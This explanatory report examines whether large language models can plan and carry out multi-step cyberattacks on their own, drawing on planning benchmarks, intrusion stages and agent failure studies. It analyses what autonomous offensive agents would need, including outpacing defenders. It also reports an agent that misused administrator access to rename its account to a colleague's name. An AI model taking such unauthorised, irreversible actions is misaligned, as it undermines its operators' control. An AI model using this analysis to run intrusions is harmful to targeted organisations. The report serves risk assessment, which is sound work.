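# Can large language models plan and carry out a multi-step cyberattack on their own?

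## What counts as planning, and what would a sophisticated attack demand of it?

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into computer systems to steal from them, change them or stop them working. Some attacks take a single step, such as guessing the password to an online account. Others target one organisation through a long chain of steps, and the groundwork alone can take months, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted in *Common cyber attacks* (2016). Until recently, a long attack needed skilled people from start to finish. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may change that. Whether a model can run such an attack on its own depends partly on its skill at each step and partly on its ability to plan, which means choosing steps that lead towards the goal and reconsidering when one fails.

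### Planning as computer science defines it

Researchers have been writing planning programs since at least 1971, and they have an exact definition of the simplest case, called classical planning. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, gives the standard version. A state is a list of facts, each either true or false. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can be taken, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A planning problem consists of the available actions, a starting state and a goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, with each action's preconditions holding when it is taken.

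Suppose a company is moving its servers, the computers that run its website and hold its files, to a new building. One action is "load server 1 onto the van". Its preconditions are that server 1 is switched off and that a copy of its data exists. Its effects are that server 1 is on the van and no longer in its rack. The goal is for every server to be running at the new site. A plan that loads the server before anyone has copied the data is invalid, and a program can detect the mistake by checking the preconditions, without any other information about servers.

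An intrusion fits the same form. *Automated Adversary Emulation* (Miller, Alford and colleagues, 2018) defines the problem as π = ⟨P, A, I, G⟩, where P is the set of all relevant facts about the network, A is the set of actions, I is the set of facts true at the start, and G is the set of facts the attacker wants to make true. A solution is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ that leads from I to G.

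*Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015) describes the commercial use of such planners in security since 2010. The company Core Security built one into a product for penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. The planner worked from a full map of the network, and each action took the attacker from a machine it already controlled to a neighbouring one. Hoffmann points out that if the goal is a single machine, the best plan is the shortest path across the map, which computers can find easily. So an attack is easy to plan with a complete and correct map, which an intruder from outside does not have.

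### Plans fixed in advance and plans revised on the way

A fixed plan settles every action before work begins. It can include branches, such as fetching the spare if server 1 does not start at the new site. Branches help as long as the planner can list what might happen. A revised plan leaves later actions open, and the planner reconsiders them after each observation.

Hoffmann describes a mathematical version of revision. The attacker starts with probabilities over what the network might look like and refines them with each observation. The attacker then follows a policy, a rule that picks the next action from everything done and seen so far. A policy also counts as a plan, although it can't be written out as a list of steps. This approach needs a lot of computing. When Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann tried it in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (a POMDP is the standard model of acting on incomplete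 information), models with more than one machine were infeasible, so they had to treat the machines one at a time.

Miller and colleagues think that even this understates the difficulty. A planner can prepare for an attempt that may either work or fail, because it knows both outcomes in advance. But an intruder that searches a machine may find accounts and other machines it didn't know existed, and it cannot prepare a branch for those. In their notation, the attacker works only with Fᵢ, the part of P that it knows about at moment i, and it has to act in order to make Fᵢ larger. They conclude that an intruder faces a problem of selection, in which it picks the best action now, looks at the result, and picks again.

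Choosing again after every step is still not enough to count as planning. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare an agent that takes whatever looks best at each step with one that looks ahead. They prove that, however single steps are scored, there are situations in which the step-by-step agent ends with nothing even though a good outcome was available. They argue that good planning requires simulating where an action leads, using that outcome to make the current choice, and committing only to the next action. The proof is limited evidence about real models, because if a model's estimate of the best step already accounts for distant consequences, choosing that step is a perfectly good way to plan. Experiments are needed to show how much foresight a given model has, and Wang and colleagues ran their diagnostic tests mainly on LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from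 2024.

### Writing a plan and getting the job done

A competent manager or a language model, asked how to move a company's servers, will give a plan something like this: list the machines, copy the data, warn the staff, switch everything off, drive the machines across town, reconnect them, and test them. This is a sensible plan that hardly anyone would object to.

On moving day, someone unplugs a machine that is on nobody's list, and the payroll system stops. A backup that finished without an error turns out to be empty. The internet line at the new building is a week late, so half the servers have to stay behind, and it matters which half. By evening every machine is running, but customers still cannot log in because a supplier's system is sending them to the old address. Each time, somebody has to notice the problem, find its cause, and change the next steps without breaking what already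 works. A longer document would have covered one or two of these problems, but not all of them, because some of the facts only came to light once the work had started.

Execution means carrying out a plan in an environment that reacts, and repairing the plan when a step fails. In *The actor's view of automated planning and acting*, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014) complained that their field had produced many planners but very few systems that could act. One of their examples is the management of the port of Bremen, which handles millions of cars. The overall plan has six steps (unload, unpack, store, wait for an order, treat, deliver), and they call generating it "obvious and unnecessary". The hard part is turning "store" into particular movements of particular cars while ships arrive late and parking areas fill up. Similarly, a model's convincing outline of an attack shows that the model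 knows how attacks usually go, but it is weak evidence that the model could carry one out.

### Language models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. On its own it produces only text, so a plan it writes has no effect until a person or another program acts on it.

An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026), a paper on agents in practice hacking contests, describes the cycle as thought, action and observation, with a memory that carries information from one round to the next. The model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, limits this memory, so in a long job the early rounds may no longer fit.

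A test result depends on both the model and its harness, the software that passes the model's chosen commands to real tools, returns the output, stores notes and supplies standing instructions. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) identifies four components that recur across 36 general-purpose systems: a planning mechanism, a memory, connections to tools, and a routine with which the agent reviews its own mistakes. Better connections to tools reduce execution failures, which the survey puts at about 19.7% of all failures in published comparisons. The harness can also determine whether the agent replans. In one common arrangement, a planner writes the whole plan and an executor follows it without going back. This stops the agent from dithering between options, according to *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, but it also prevents a system that could otherwise revise its plan from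 doing so.

The token budget is the total amount of text that a model may read and write in one attempt. It differs from the context window, which limits how much the model can consider at one moment. Since each token takes computing time, the budget is a rough measure of money and effort. A model that fails with a small budget may succeed with a larger one.

### The stages of an intrusion

NCSC divides most attacks into four main stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. Its account of the last also covers consolidation and exit, and separating those out gives six:

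- Survey: the attacker gathers information about the target and looks for weaknesses.
- Delivery: the attacker gets into a position from which it can use a weakness.
- Breach: the attacker uses the weakness and gains unauthorised access.
- Consolidation: the attacker explores the network, widens its access and secures its presence.
- Affect: the attacker does what it came to do, such as stealing, altering or disrupting.
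- Exit: the more capable attacker leaves and removes the evidence.

Security specialists call the first entry into a network "initial access". The stages can repeat, since what an attacker learns inside one machine may lead them to survey the next. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a more detailed catalogue of attackers' behaviour called ATT&CK. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the version of 28 April 2026 has 15 categories of tactical goal for attacks on organisations' networks.

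These lists resemble the six-step plan for the port of Bremen. They fit nearly every intrusion and settle very little about any particular one.

### Six demands on the attacker's planning

Skill at single steps is also a poor guide to planning ability. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, writes in a working draft, *CyScenarioBench*, that models commonly do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, choose between branches or fix their own errors. Irregular gives no figures for how often this happens, but the distinction is useful for separating tests of a single task, a sequence of steps and a whole campaign. A campaign against a well-defended organisation makes at least six demands that a single task may not.

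1. Deriving intermediate goals from a bare objective. "Get the customer records" names no machine, no account and no order of work. The attacker has to work out where the records probably are, who can reach them, and what would be worth having on the way. Human intruders, as Miller and colleagues describe them, start with a loose mental playbook and settle the order as they go.

2. Acting on incomplete information. Professional testers discover a network piece by piece and do not know how a machine is set up until they examine it, as *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) explains. Even then they cannot be sure that an attempt will work. The attacker has to judge when it knows enough, because looking around takes time and may attract attention.

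3. Keeping an accurate record over hundreds of actions. The record covers what the attacker has found, what it has tried, which access it holds and which of its beliefs are only guesses. *MazeRunner* (2026), a design for an automated penetration tester, counts lasting memory and the ability to combine pieces of evidence from distant points in time among the requirements of effective planning. A detail from the twelfth action may matter for the first time at the three hundredth. False entries can do more damage than gaps, since an agent that wrongly believes it controls a machine will build further steps on that belief.

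4. Noticing failure and replanning. A failed step does not always produce an error message. When it does, the attacker still has to decide whether it made a slip and should try again, or whether the route is closed. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) lists the decision to switch between attack paths among the tasks that strain language models. Small errors that nobody corrects can also compound.

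5. Devising a method where no known one works. NCSC distinguishes commodity tools, which anyone can find on the internet, from bespoke ones that somebody develops for a specific purpose. Attackers usually try the commodity tools first, and even determined ones often get through several stages with nothing else. Many harmful attacks therefore never make this demand. It arises when the target has fixed its known weaknesses, and OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability, the highest level in its risk framework, turns partly on it.

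6. Finishing before defenders stop the attack. The planning models that Hoffmann reviews mostly assume that an attacker never loses what it has gained, and they leave out the possibility that detection ends the attack. Active defenders, the people or systems that respond while an intrusion is under way, can close an account or disconnect a machine, and then a plan that was sound an hour ago no longer works. Irregular includes monitoring tools that respond to the attacker in its test environments for this reason. The demand also conflicts with the others, because gathering more information and checking each result both take time.

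### Four questions about autonomy

Reports often call AI-driven attacks "autonomous" without specifying which part of the work the AI did without people. To make the claim more exact, we can ask who chose the target, who chose the route to it, who carried out the steps, and who checked the results. The answers can differ within one attack, as three simplified cases show.

| Case | Target | Route | Steps | Results |
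|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model advises a human attacker | Person | Person, on the model's advice | Person | Person |
| A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine | Whatever machine it can reach | Its author, in advance | Program | Often nobody |
| An agent receives a named target and an objective | Person | Model | Model | Model, perhaps with a person afterwards |

Worms were spreading without an operator decades before language models existed, so an attack that runs with no person at the keyboard is not new. A language model would add something if it could choose a route through a network it had never seen, and change that route as it went. It would also have to judge whether each step had worked, because an agent that mistakes a failed step for a success will base its next steps on a false assumption. A person who reads the output and corrects the agent's mistakes is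 doing part of the planning, even if that person never types a command.

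## Can language models write correct plans?

The best models have gone from usually failing to usually succeeding on the puzzles that researchers have used since 2022 to test planning. In most of these tests, the model reads the rules, the starting position and the goal, then writes out every step before any is carried out. A program checks the plan, so the tests measure planning separately from execution.

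### A small problem and its proof

Much of the argument has been about Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. The hand can pick up a block only if the block is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it, and can put it on the table or on another clear block. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) gives an example with four blocks. The blue block is on the orange one, the orange, red and yellow blocks are on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is to have the orange block on top of the blue one.

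| Step | What must be true first | What becomes true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Take blue off orange | Blue is on orange; blue is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds blue; orange is clear |
| 2. Put blue on the table | The hand holds blue | Blue is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
| 3. Pick up orange | Orange is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds orange |
| 4. Stack orange on blue | The hand holds orange; blue is clear | Orange is on blue; the hand is empty |

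The checker starts with a list of the facts that are initially true. At each step, it checks whether the step's preconditions are on the list. If they all are, it adds the facts that the step makes true, deletes those that the step makes false, and moves on. After the last step, it checks whether the goal is on the list. Here every step passes and "orange is on blue" is on the final list, so the plan is valid. Without step 2, the check would fail at "pick up orange", because the hand would still be holding blue.

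A fluent explanation doesn't affect this result, which is useful because models can invent justifications for wrong answers. OpenAI's o1 model once defended a wrong answer by claiming that a block two places above another counted as being "on" it. The checker also accepts inefficient plans as long as they are valid. Valmeekam and colleagues give an example that counted as a success even though GPT-4 moved a block unnecessarily and took six steps instead of four.

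### The same problem in meaningless words

PlanBench includes a disguised version of the puzzle called Mystery Blocksworld. Picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down becomes "succumb", stacking becomes "overcome" and unstacking becomes "feast". An empty hand is "harmony", and a block that sits on another "craves" it. The problem above now begins with object b craving object c, and the goal is for c to crave b. The solution is to feast b from c, succumb b, attack c, and overcome c from b. These are the same four moves as before, and the model receives the full rules for each. Another version replaces the words with random strings of letters and digits.

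The disguise tests whether a model works from the stated rules or relies on training text about stacking blocks. An ordinary planning program treats the versions as identical because it doesn't use the meanings of words. A model that reasons only from the rules should also do about equally well on both. A much lower score on the disguised version suggests that the model depended on familiar language, although misleading words might also make the rules harder to follow, as they would for a person.

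### PlanBench, o1 and the claim that models cannot plan

The main PlanBench set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and each problem's shortest solution takes 2 to 16 steps. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of them. In a replanning test, the researchers carried out part of a plan, changed the position of a block and asked for a new plan from there. GPT-4 succeeded 48.1% of the time. When they gave it a sequence of moves and asked how the blocks would be arranged afterwards, it was right 31.8% of the time.

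Scores on the disguised problems were far lower. GPT-4 solved about 10% of them when the researchers told it how to translate the strange words back into blocks, and at most 4.3% without this help. By September 2024, the best ordinary language model on the plain version was Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, which scored 62.6%, but no ordinary language model had reached 5% on the disguised version.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and a co-author of these studies, concluded that language models do something close to retrieval, producing text that resembles plans they have seen without working out whether the steps fit together. He and his colleagues made this claim in a 2024 position paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. In an LLM-Modulo system, the model proposes a plan, a reliable checker tests it, and the system releases only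 a plan that passes. Valmeekam and colleagues report that such a system had already solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld problems and 70% of problems about delivering packages. Kambhampati's claim was therefore about the model by itself, and it allowed that a larger system containing a model could be capable.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers. Valmeekam and colleagues tested the preview version within about a week.

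| Test of o1-preview | Result |
|---|---|
| 600 Blocksworld problems in plain words | 97.8% solved |
| The same problems in Mystery words | 52.8% solved |
| The same problems in random strings | 37.3% solved |
| 110 larger problems in plain words, each needing at least 20 steps | 23.6% solved |
| 100 problems with an impossible goal | 27% recognised as impossible |

The first three results are a large improvement on earlier models, which had scored close to zero on the disguised problems. The fourth shows that performance fell quickly as problems got longer, since most of the successes came on problems that needed fewer than 28 steps. On the impossible problems, o1-preview wrote a complete plan in 54 of 100 cases, and all of those plans were necessarily wrong. The paper gives network security as an example of why this matters, because an analyst may want to establish that no plan of attack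 exists. Attackers have a related problem, since one who cannot recognise a closed route will keep spending time on it.

Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program, solved all 600 problems in every version, taking about a quarter of a second on each. o1-preview cost about $42 per hundred problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a broader case against reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested the models on puzzles that can be made gradually harder, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy collapsed once the puzzles passed a certain size. The models also wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, where one would expect them to need more.

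Published replies objected that the models had hit output limits. A tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023 moves and 15 disks need 32,767. A procedure for generating the moves fits in a few lines, but the full list may be longer than anything the model can print. A score based on the full list therefore measures how much a model can write as well as whether it can plan. Critics also pointed out that some puzzles had no solution, so no answer to them could have counted as a success. Results on those puzzles don't measure planning and should be left out.

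The objection about output length is strong for the tallest towers, but it doesn't explain failures on a tower of seven disks, which takes 127 moves. A later paper, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), reports that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, solved 73% of a set of Tower of Hanoi problems of increasing size without help. Any limit the Apple researchers had found was therefore not permanent for language models in general.

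### Long plans and slips in counting

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, January 2026) again found a limit on plan length, this time in a very simple puzzle. In the game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The researchers reduced it to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the target at the other and a single box in between, so the player only has to walk to the box and keep pushing. They tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B on corridors 5 to 100 squares long, each in four orientations, and gave each one to the models eight times. Reasoning and answer together were capped at 32,768 tokens.

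Performance declined once a solution needed more than about 25 moves. Monti and colleagues blame this largely on miscounting. If a model has a small chance p of losing count at each square, its chance of getting through ℓ squares is roughly (1 − p)^ℓ. If p is 2%, this is about 60% for 25 squares and 13% for 100. The models wrote more as the corridors got longer, whereas the Apple researchers had observed models writing less. In the longest corridors, they often repeated the same reasoning until they reached the cap.

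Monti and colleagues then let GPT-5-mini pass the puzzle to a formal planner, which improved the results only slightly. The model wrote grammatically correct problem descriptions nearly every time, but many described a corridor of the wrong length, so the planner correctly solved a different puzzle from the one the model had been given.

Monti and colleagues describe their corridors as mainly a sanity check and warn that success or failure on them may not transfer to richer problems. The limit also varies greatly between models. On the longest corridors, of 90 to 100 squares, GPT-5-mini solved about 13%, while La Malfa and colleagues found that two small Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, solved 78% and 76% without tools. The Google models use the same kind of technology, so the decline after 25 moves looks like a weakness of the particular models Monti and colleagues tested.

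### Models against planning programs

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) provides the best evidence that language models can plan. The study has since been extended to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers generated 360 new problems from eight puzzle families used in the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the answers. Some were far larger than anything in PlanBench, with up to 477 blocks in the Blocksworld problems. The models worked without tools, and the researchers verified every plan with a checker. The planning programs used for comparison had half an hour per problem.

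| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a competition winner | 234 | 234 |

Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on puzzles in which similar actions repeat. It solved 16 of 45 problems about exploration vehicles, while a standard planner solved 34.

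Random names disguise a puzzle less well than they once did. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the eight families from their structure alone, including Blocksworld and Sokoban. It never recognised the other four, but it solved only seven fewer problems in them with random names than with ordinary ones. Familiarity therefore explains little of its success. Kambhampati's explanation fitted the models of 2022 and 2023 well but does not fit this result.

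Models from the same period can still differ greatly. La Malfa and colleagues built a pipeline in which a model translates a problem into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) and a planning program then solves it. They compared the pipeline with the model's unaided answers on four sets of PlanBench problems.

| Problem set | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with pipeline | Gemini 3 Flash alone |
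|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% |
| Logistics with obscured names | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% |

Whether language models seem to need a planner depends on which model is tested. Without help, Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on the four sets, and GPT-5.4 averaged about 28%. GPT-5.4's low scores should be treated with caution, because the much smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on the same sets, and it is hard to believe that the larger and newer model was so much worse at planning. GPT-5.4's settings may be part of the explanation, since a model that answers at once can do much worse than one that first reasons at length. The scoring was also less exact than in the study by Corrêa and colleagues, because GPT-5-mini judged the answers. When it judged the same unaided GPT-5.4 answers three times,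 the success rates on these sets varied by 6 to 10 percentage points. That variation is too small to explain the gap between the two GPT models, but it makes small differences in the table meaningless.

### One planning ability or two

A single success rate may not show why a model failed. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (July 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues looked for separate abilities behind the scores. They used ACPBench-Hard, a test with 1,040 questions of eight types. Some ask which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others ask which facts could ever become true from the current state, or which must become true on every route to the goal.

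The researchers borrowed a statistical method from educational testing, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The version that best balanced fit and simplicity had two abilities, combined by multiplication:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because the terms multiply, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on one part of a question and a 10% chance on the other has a 9% chance overall.

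Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities: operational reasoning, or following the effects of single actions, and structural enumeration, or working out what is reachable and what every route must pass through. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were better at operational reasoning but barely better at structural enumeration. On questions about which actions could ever become possible, models that reasoned first were right 63% of the time when answering yes or no, but 2.8% of the time when they had to produce the answer themselves.

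An intruder needs both operational reasoning, which is knowing what a particular step would do, and structural enumeration, such as seeing that every route to the customer records passes through one administrator's account. Structural enumeration lets an attacker choose a sensible intermediate goal. But the largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the study included no leading commercial system. The researchers acknowledge that larger models might behave differently. The results of Corrêa and colleagues suggest that some do, because it is hard to see how a model could solve hundreds of new planning problems with almost no sense of what is reachable.

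### Models released since September 2026

Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, tested several of the newest models in October on a four-by-four board of numbered tiles with one gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until they are in order. Some boards also had up to three blocked squares. Each model was given 320 boards, three times each, and had to write the complete solution in one response, without tools. Each board's shortest solution took 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves.

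OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 solved every board in the main set on every attempt. They also solved every board in a harder set whose shortest solutions took 50 or 60 moves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.5% of the main set, and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 56%. In most of their failures, the moves were legal but led to the wrong final position.

Astra's plans got perfect scores but were longer than necessary, by about 8 moves on the main set and about 71 on the harder one. Extra moves are harmless in a puzzle, but in a monitored network each one gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack.

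The choice of boards also made the task easier in one respect. To be certain of the shortest solution, Cheng and Ling used only boards that can be solved with every move bringing a tile closer to its place, so a solver never has to move away from the goal to reach it. Intruders often have to take such detours, for example by taking over a machine that holds nothing of interest because it connects to one that does.

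Astra still does poorly on some other puzzles. In *MindTopo* (2026), a September test of reasoning about topology (how things connect and enclose each other, whatever their exact shape), Astra averaged 49.8% on the planning tasks. On the easy level it scored 81.9%, compared with 99.9% for people. Perfect results on sliding tiles therefore do not mean that Astra can plan in general, even for puzzles with complete rules.

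### Failure on a puzzle, success with tools

The puzzle tests forbid much of what an agent would normally do. An agent attacking a network has at least one computer, and it can write a search program or call a planner. GPT-5.4's score on one problem set rose from 7.3% to 100% when a planner did the searching. A harness can provide the same kind of help, so a system may plan well even if the model inside it scores poorly unaided.

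Feedback matters as much as tools. In a SokoBench corridor, one counting error makes the whole answer wrong, because the model cannot check the board again. An agent sees the result of each action, so it can recover from a mistake if it notices it and can still undo the damage.

The disguised names in Mystery Blocksworld remove a kind of help that real attackers have. Real software has recognisable names and public documentation, and many organisations set up their networks in similar ways. A model that relies on having read about such systems may reason poorly in Kambhampati's sense and still choose the right step. The Mystery Blocksworld score is therefore good evidence of how a model plans, but weaker evidence of whether it could break into an ordinary company.

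Tools can also make a model perform worse. With La Malfa and colleagues' pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 78% to 20% on the long corridors. Huang and colleagues asked a 27-billion-parameter model to write its own program for listing everything reachable from a given state. Its accuracy on one type of question dropped from 56.9% to 35.4%, mostly because it described the problem wrongly or made mistakes in the program's search. When they gave it a correct and complete list, its accuracy rose to 70%. As with the miscounted corridors, a planner or program is reliable only if the model describes the problem correctly.

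### Success on a puzzle, failure in an unknown network

Describing the situation correctly is harder in an unmapped network than in these tests, where every puzzle comes with a complete list of possible actions and the effects of each action are certain. The commercial planners that Hoffmann described could already find attack routes with that much information, so a language model that matches a planner on fully described problems is only doing what older software could do.

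Cheng and Ling's boards were also all solvable, so their results do not show whether Astra would recognise an unsolvable one. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) included ten unsolvable tasks among its fifty, and the systems tested recognised them in fewer than 10% of attempts. The study appeared in October 2026 but used older models, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 generation, and newer ones may do better.

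The same study compared writing a plan with acting step by step. The best system solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance, but no system solved more than 40% when it had to act. In principle, acting is no harder, because an agent could request the full task description, write the same plan and carry it out. The study proves that this would do at least as well, given enough steps. The agents mostly made changes without first checking the current state, and most failed runs ended when the agent tried an action that was not possible at that moment.

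## Why can a convincing plan fail when it is carried out?

A long task gives an agent many chances to make a mistake, even when its plan is correct. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) describes a test in which language models had to carry out plans that people had written for tasks on websites. The models reached a plan completion rate of 38.5% and finished 36.4% of the tasks. About a third of their actions were redundant, and they often repeated an action that had just failed.

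### The arithmetic of compounding errors

The estimate for counting errors in the SokoBench corridors applies to any task whose steps are all necessary. If each of n steps succeeds with probability s, whatever happened on the others, the chances multiply:

P(success) = sⁿ

If each step succeeds or fails independently, a 32-step attack has about a 19% chance of finishing when the success rate per step is 95%, and about 72% when it is 99%. Raising the success rate of every step by four percentage points therefore nearly quadruples the chance of finishing.

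If each step succeeds independently with probability s, the chance of completing every step falls to one half after ln(0.5) / ln(s) steps. That is about 14 steps at 95% per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this relationship to argue that gains that look tiny on short tests can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. The constant-hazard model of time horizons applies the same idea to minutes of work instead of steps.

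Now suppose that the agent notices every failure, undoes any damage and tries the step once more. The step fails only if both attempts fail, which has probability (1 − s)², so the formula becomes:

P(success) = [1 − (1 − s)²]ⁿ

If each attempt at a step succeeds 95% of the time, allowing one retry raises the success rate per step to 99.75% and the chance of finishing 32 steps from 19% to about 92%. This helps more than raising the accuracy of each step to 99% without retries. But the agent can only retry failures it notices, and if it notices only half of them, the chance of finishing is about 43%.

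### Where real tasks depart from the formula

Real errors are not independent. *World Model Science* (2026) found that agents' errors were correlated over time and came in cascades of limited size. If errors are concentrated in a few runs, more runs will finish without any errors than the formula predicts. But retrying is less likely to help, because an agent that has misread the situation will probably make the same choice again.

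Agents also miss failures they have the information to notice. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs and trace each failure to its origin. The original error typically came 18% of the way into the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. The sample excludes runs in which an agent noticed its mistake and recovered, so these figures don't show how often agents miss errors in general. The systems studied, such as MetaGPT and Magentic-One, are also older than current models.

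A convincing plan can fail because some mistakes can't be undone. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Resetting the agent's memory would not have restored the account's name. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

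In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves an agent's context and working environment together, so both can return to an earlier point. The agent keeps what it learned from the failed attempt, and its success rate improved. An intruder could rewind its own machine this way, but it could not rewind the target's network or withdraw an alert that a defender had already seen.

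The formula can underestimate an attack's chance of success because it treats every step as necessary. A network may have several routes to the same records, so a failure on one might not end the attack.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning by supplying the plan. Each model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Its average success rate per turn was therefore at most about 95.5%, well below its first-turn accuracy.

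To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of the model's earlier answers in the conversation record with wrong ones, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. With a correct record, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect. The more wrong answers the record contained, the worse they did. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They argue that a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. Telling the models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing the old record helped.

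When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, the effect disappeared in this test. They were just as accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do longer calculations in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six.

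This is good evidence that newer models are less prone to self-conditioning, but the task made it unusually easy to avoid. The reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers, and they didn't need to, because all the words and numbers were still in their context. An agent carrying out an attack often has only its own record to rely on. If that record is wrong, careful reasoning will not help unless the agent checks the target machine again.

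### Choosing what looks best now

An agent can also carry out every step correctly and still fail because it chose the wrong step early on. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang and colleagues proved that this can happen to any agent that scores only the next step. They also measured how often it happened to an agent that answered questions by following links through a database of facts. They identified traps, which were links that looked best at the time but led away from the answer.

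| How the agent chose | Took a trap at the first step | Recovered after its first error |
|---|---|---|
| Best-looking next step | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Several best-looking routes kept open | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE, the researchers' planner | 17.8% | 29.7% |

Keeping more routes open did not prevent the early mistake, because the agent still ranked them by how good they looked at the time. When the researchers forced a correct first step, all the strategies they compared did about equally well, but all of them failed when the forced first step was the trap.

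These experiments used LLaMA 3.1 and GPT-4o models, which do not reason at length before acting. Training can provide much of the foresight they lacked. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, an ordinary step-by-step agent succeeded 61.3% of the time and FLARE 77.8%. A model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without a separate planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on competition puzzles also suggest that newer models look ahead better. Both improvements come from settings with known rules, so they are weaker evidence of how well an agent would plan on a network where it cannot predict what a step will reveal.

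### Losing track of the situation

An agent has to know the current state before it can choose the next step. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested whether ChatGPT could keep track of a simulated set of ten boxes as researchers changed the situation step by step. The model's accuracy fell as the changes accumulated. Later situations are often more complicated, but tests that started from already complicated situations showed that complexity alone did not account for the decline. Worked examples helped, but only for a limited number of steps.

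Stronger models still have this problem when the task is less tidy. *OdysseyArena* (2026), a set of long interactive tasks, includes a manual review of 47 runs that Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed. In 27 of them, the model had collected the relevant information but did not find it again or give it enough weight when it was needed.

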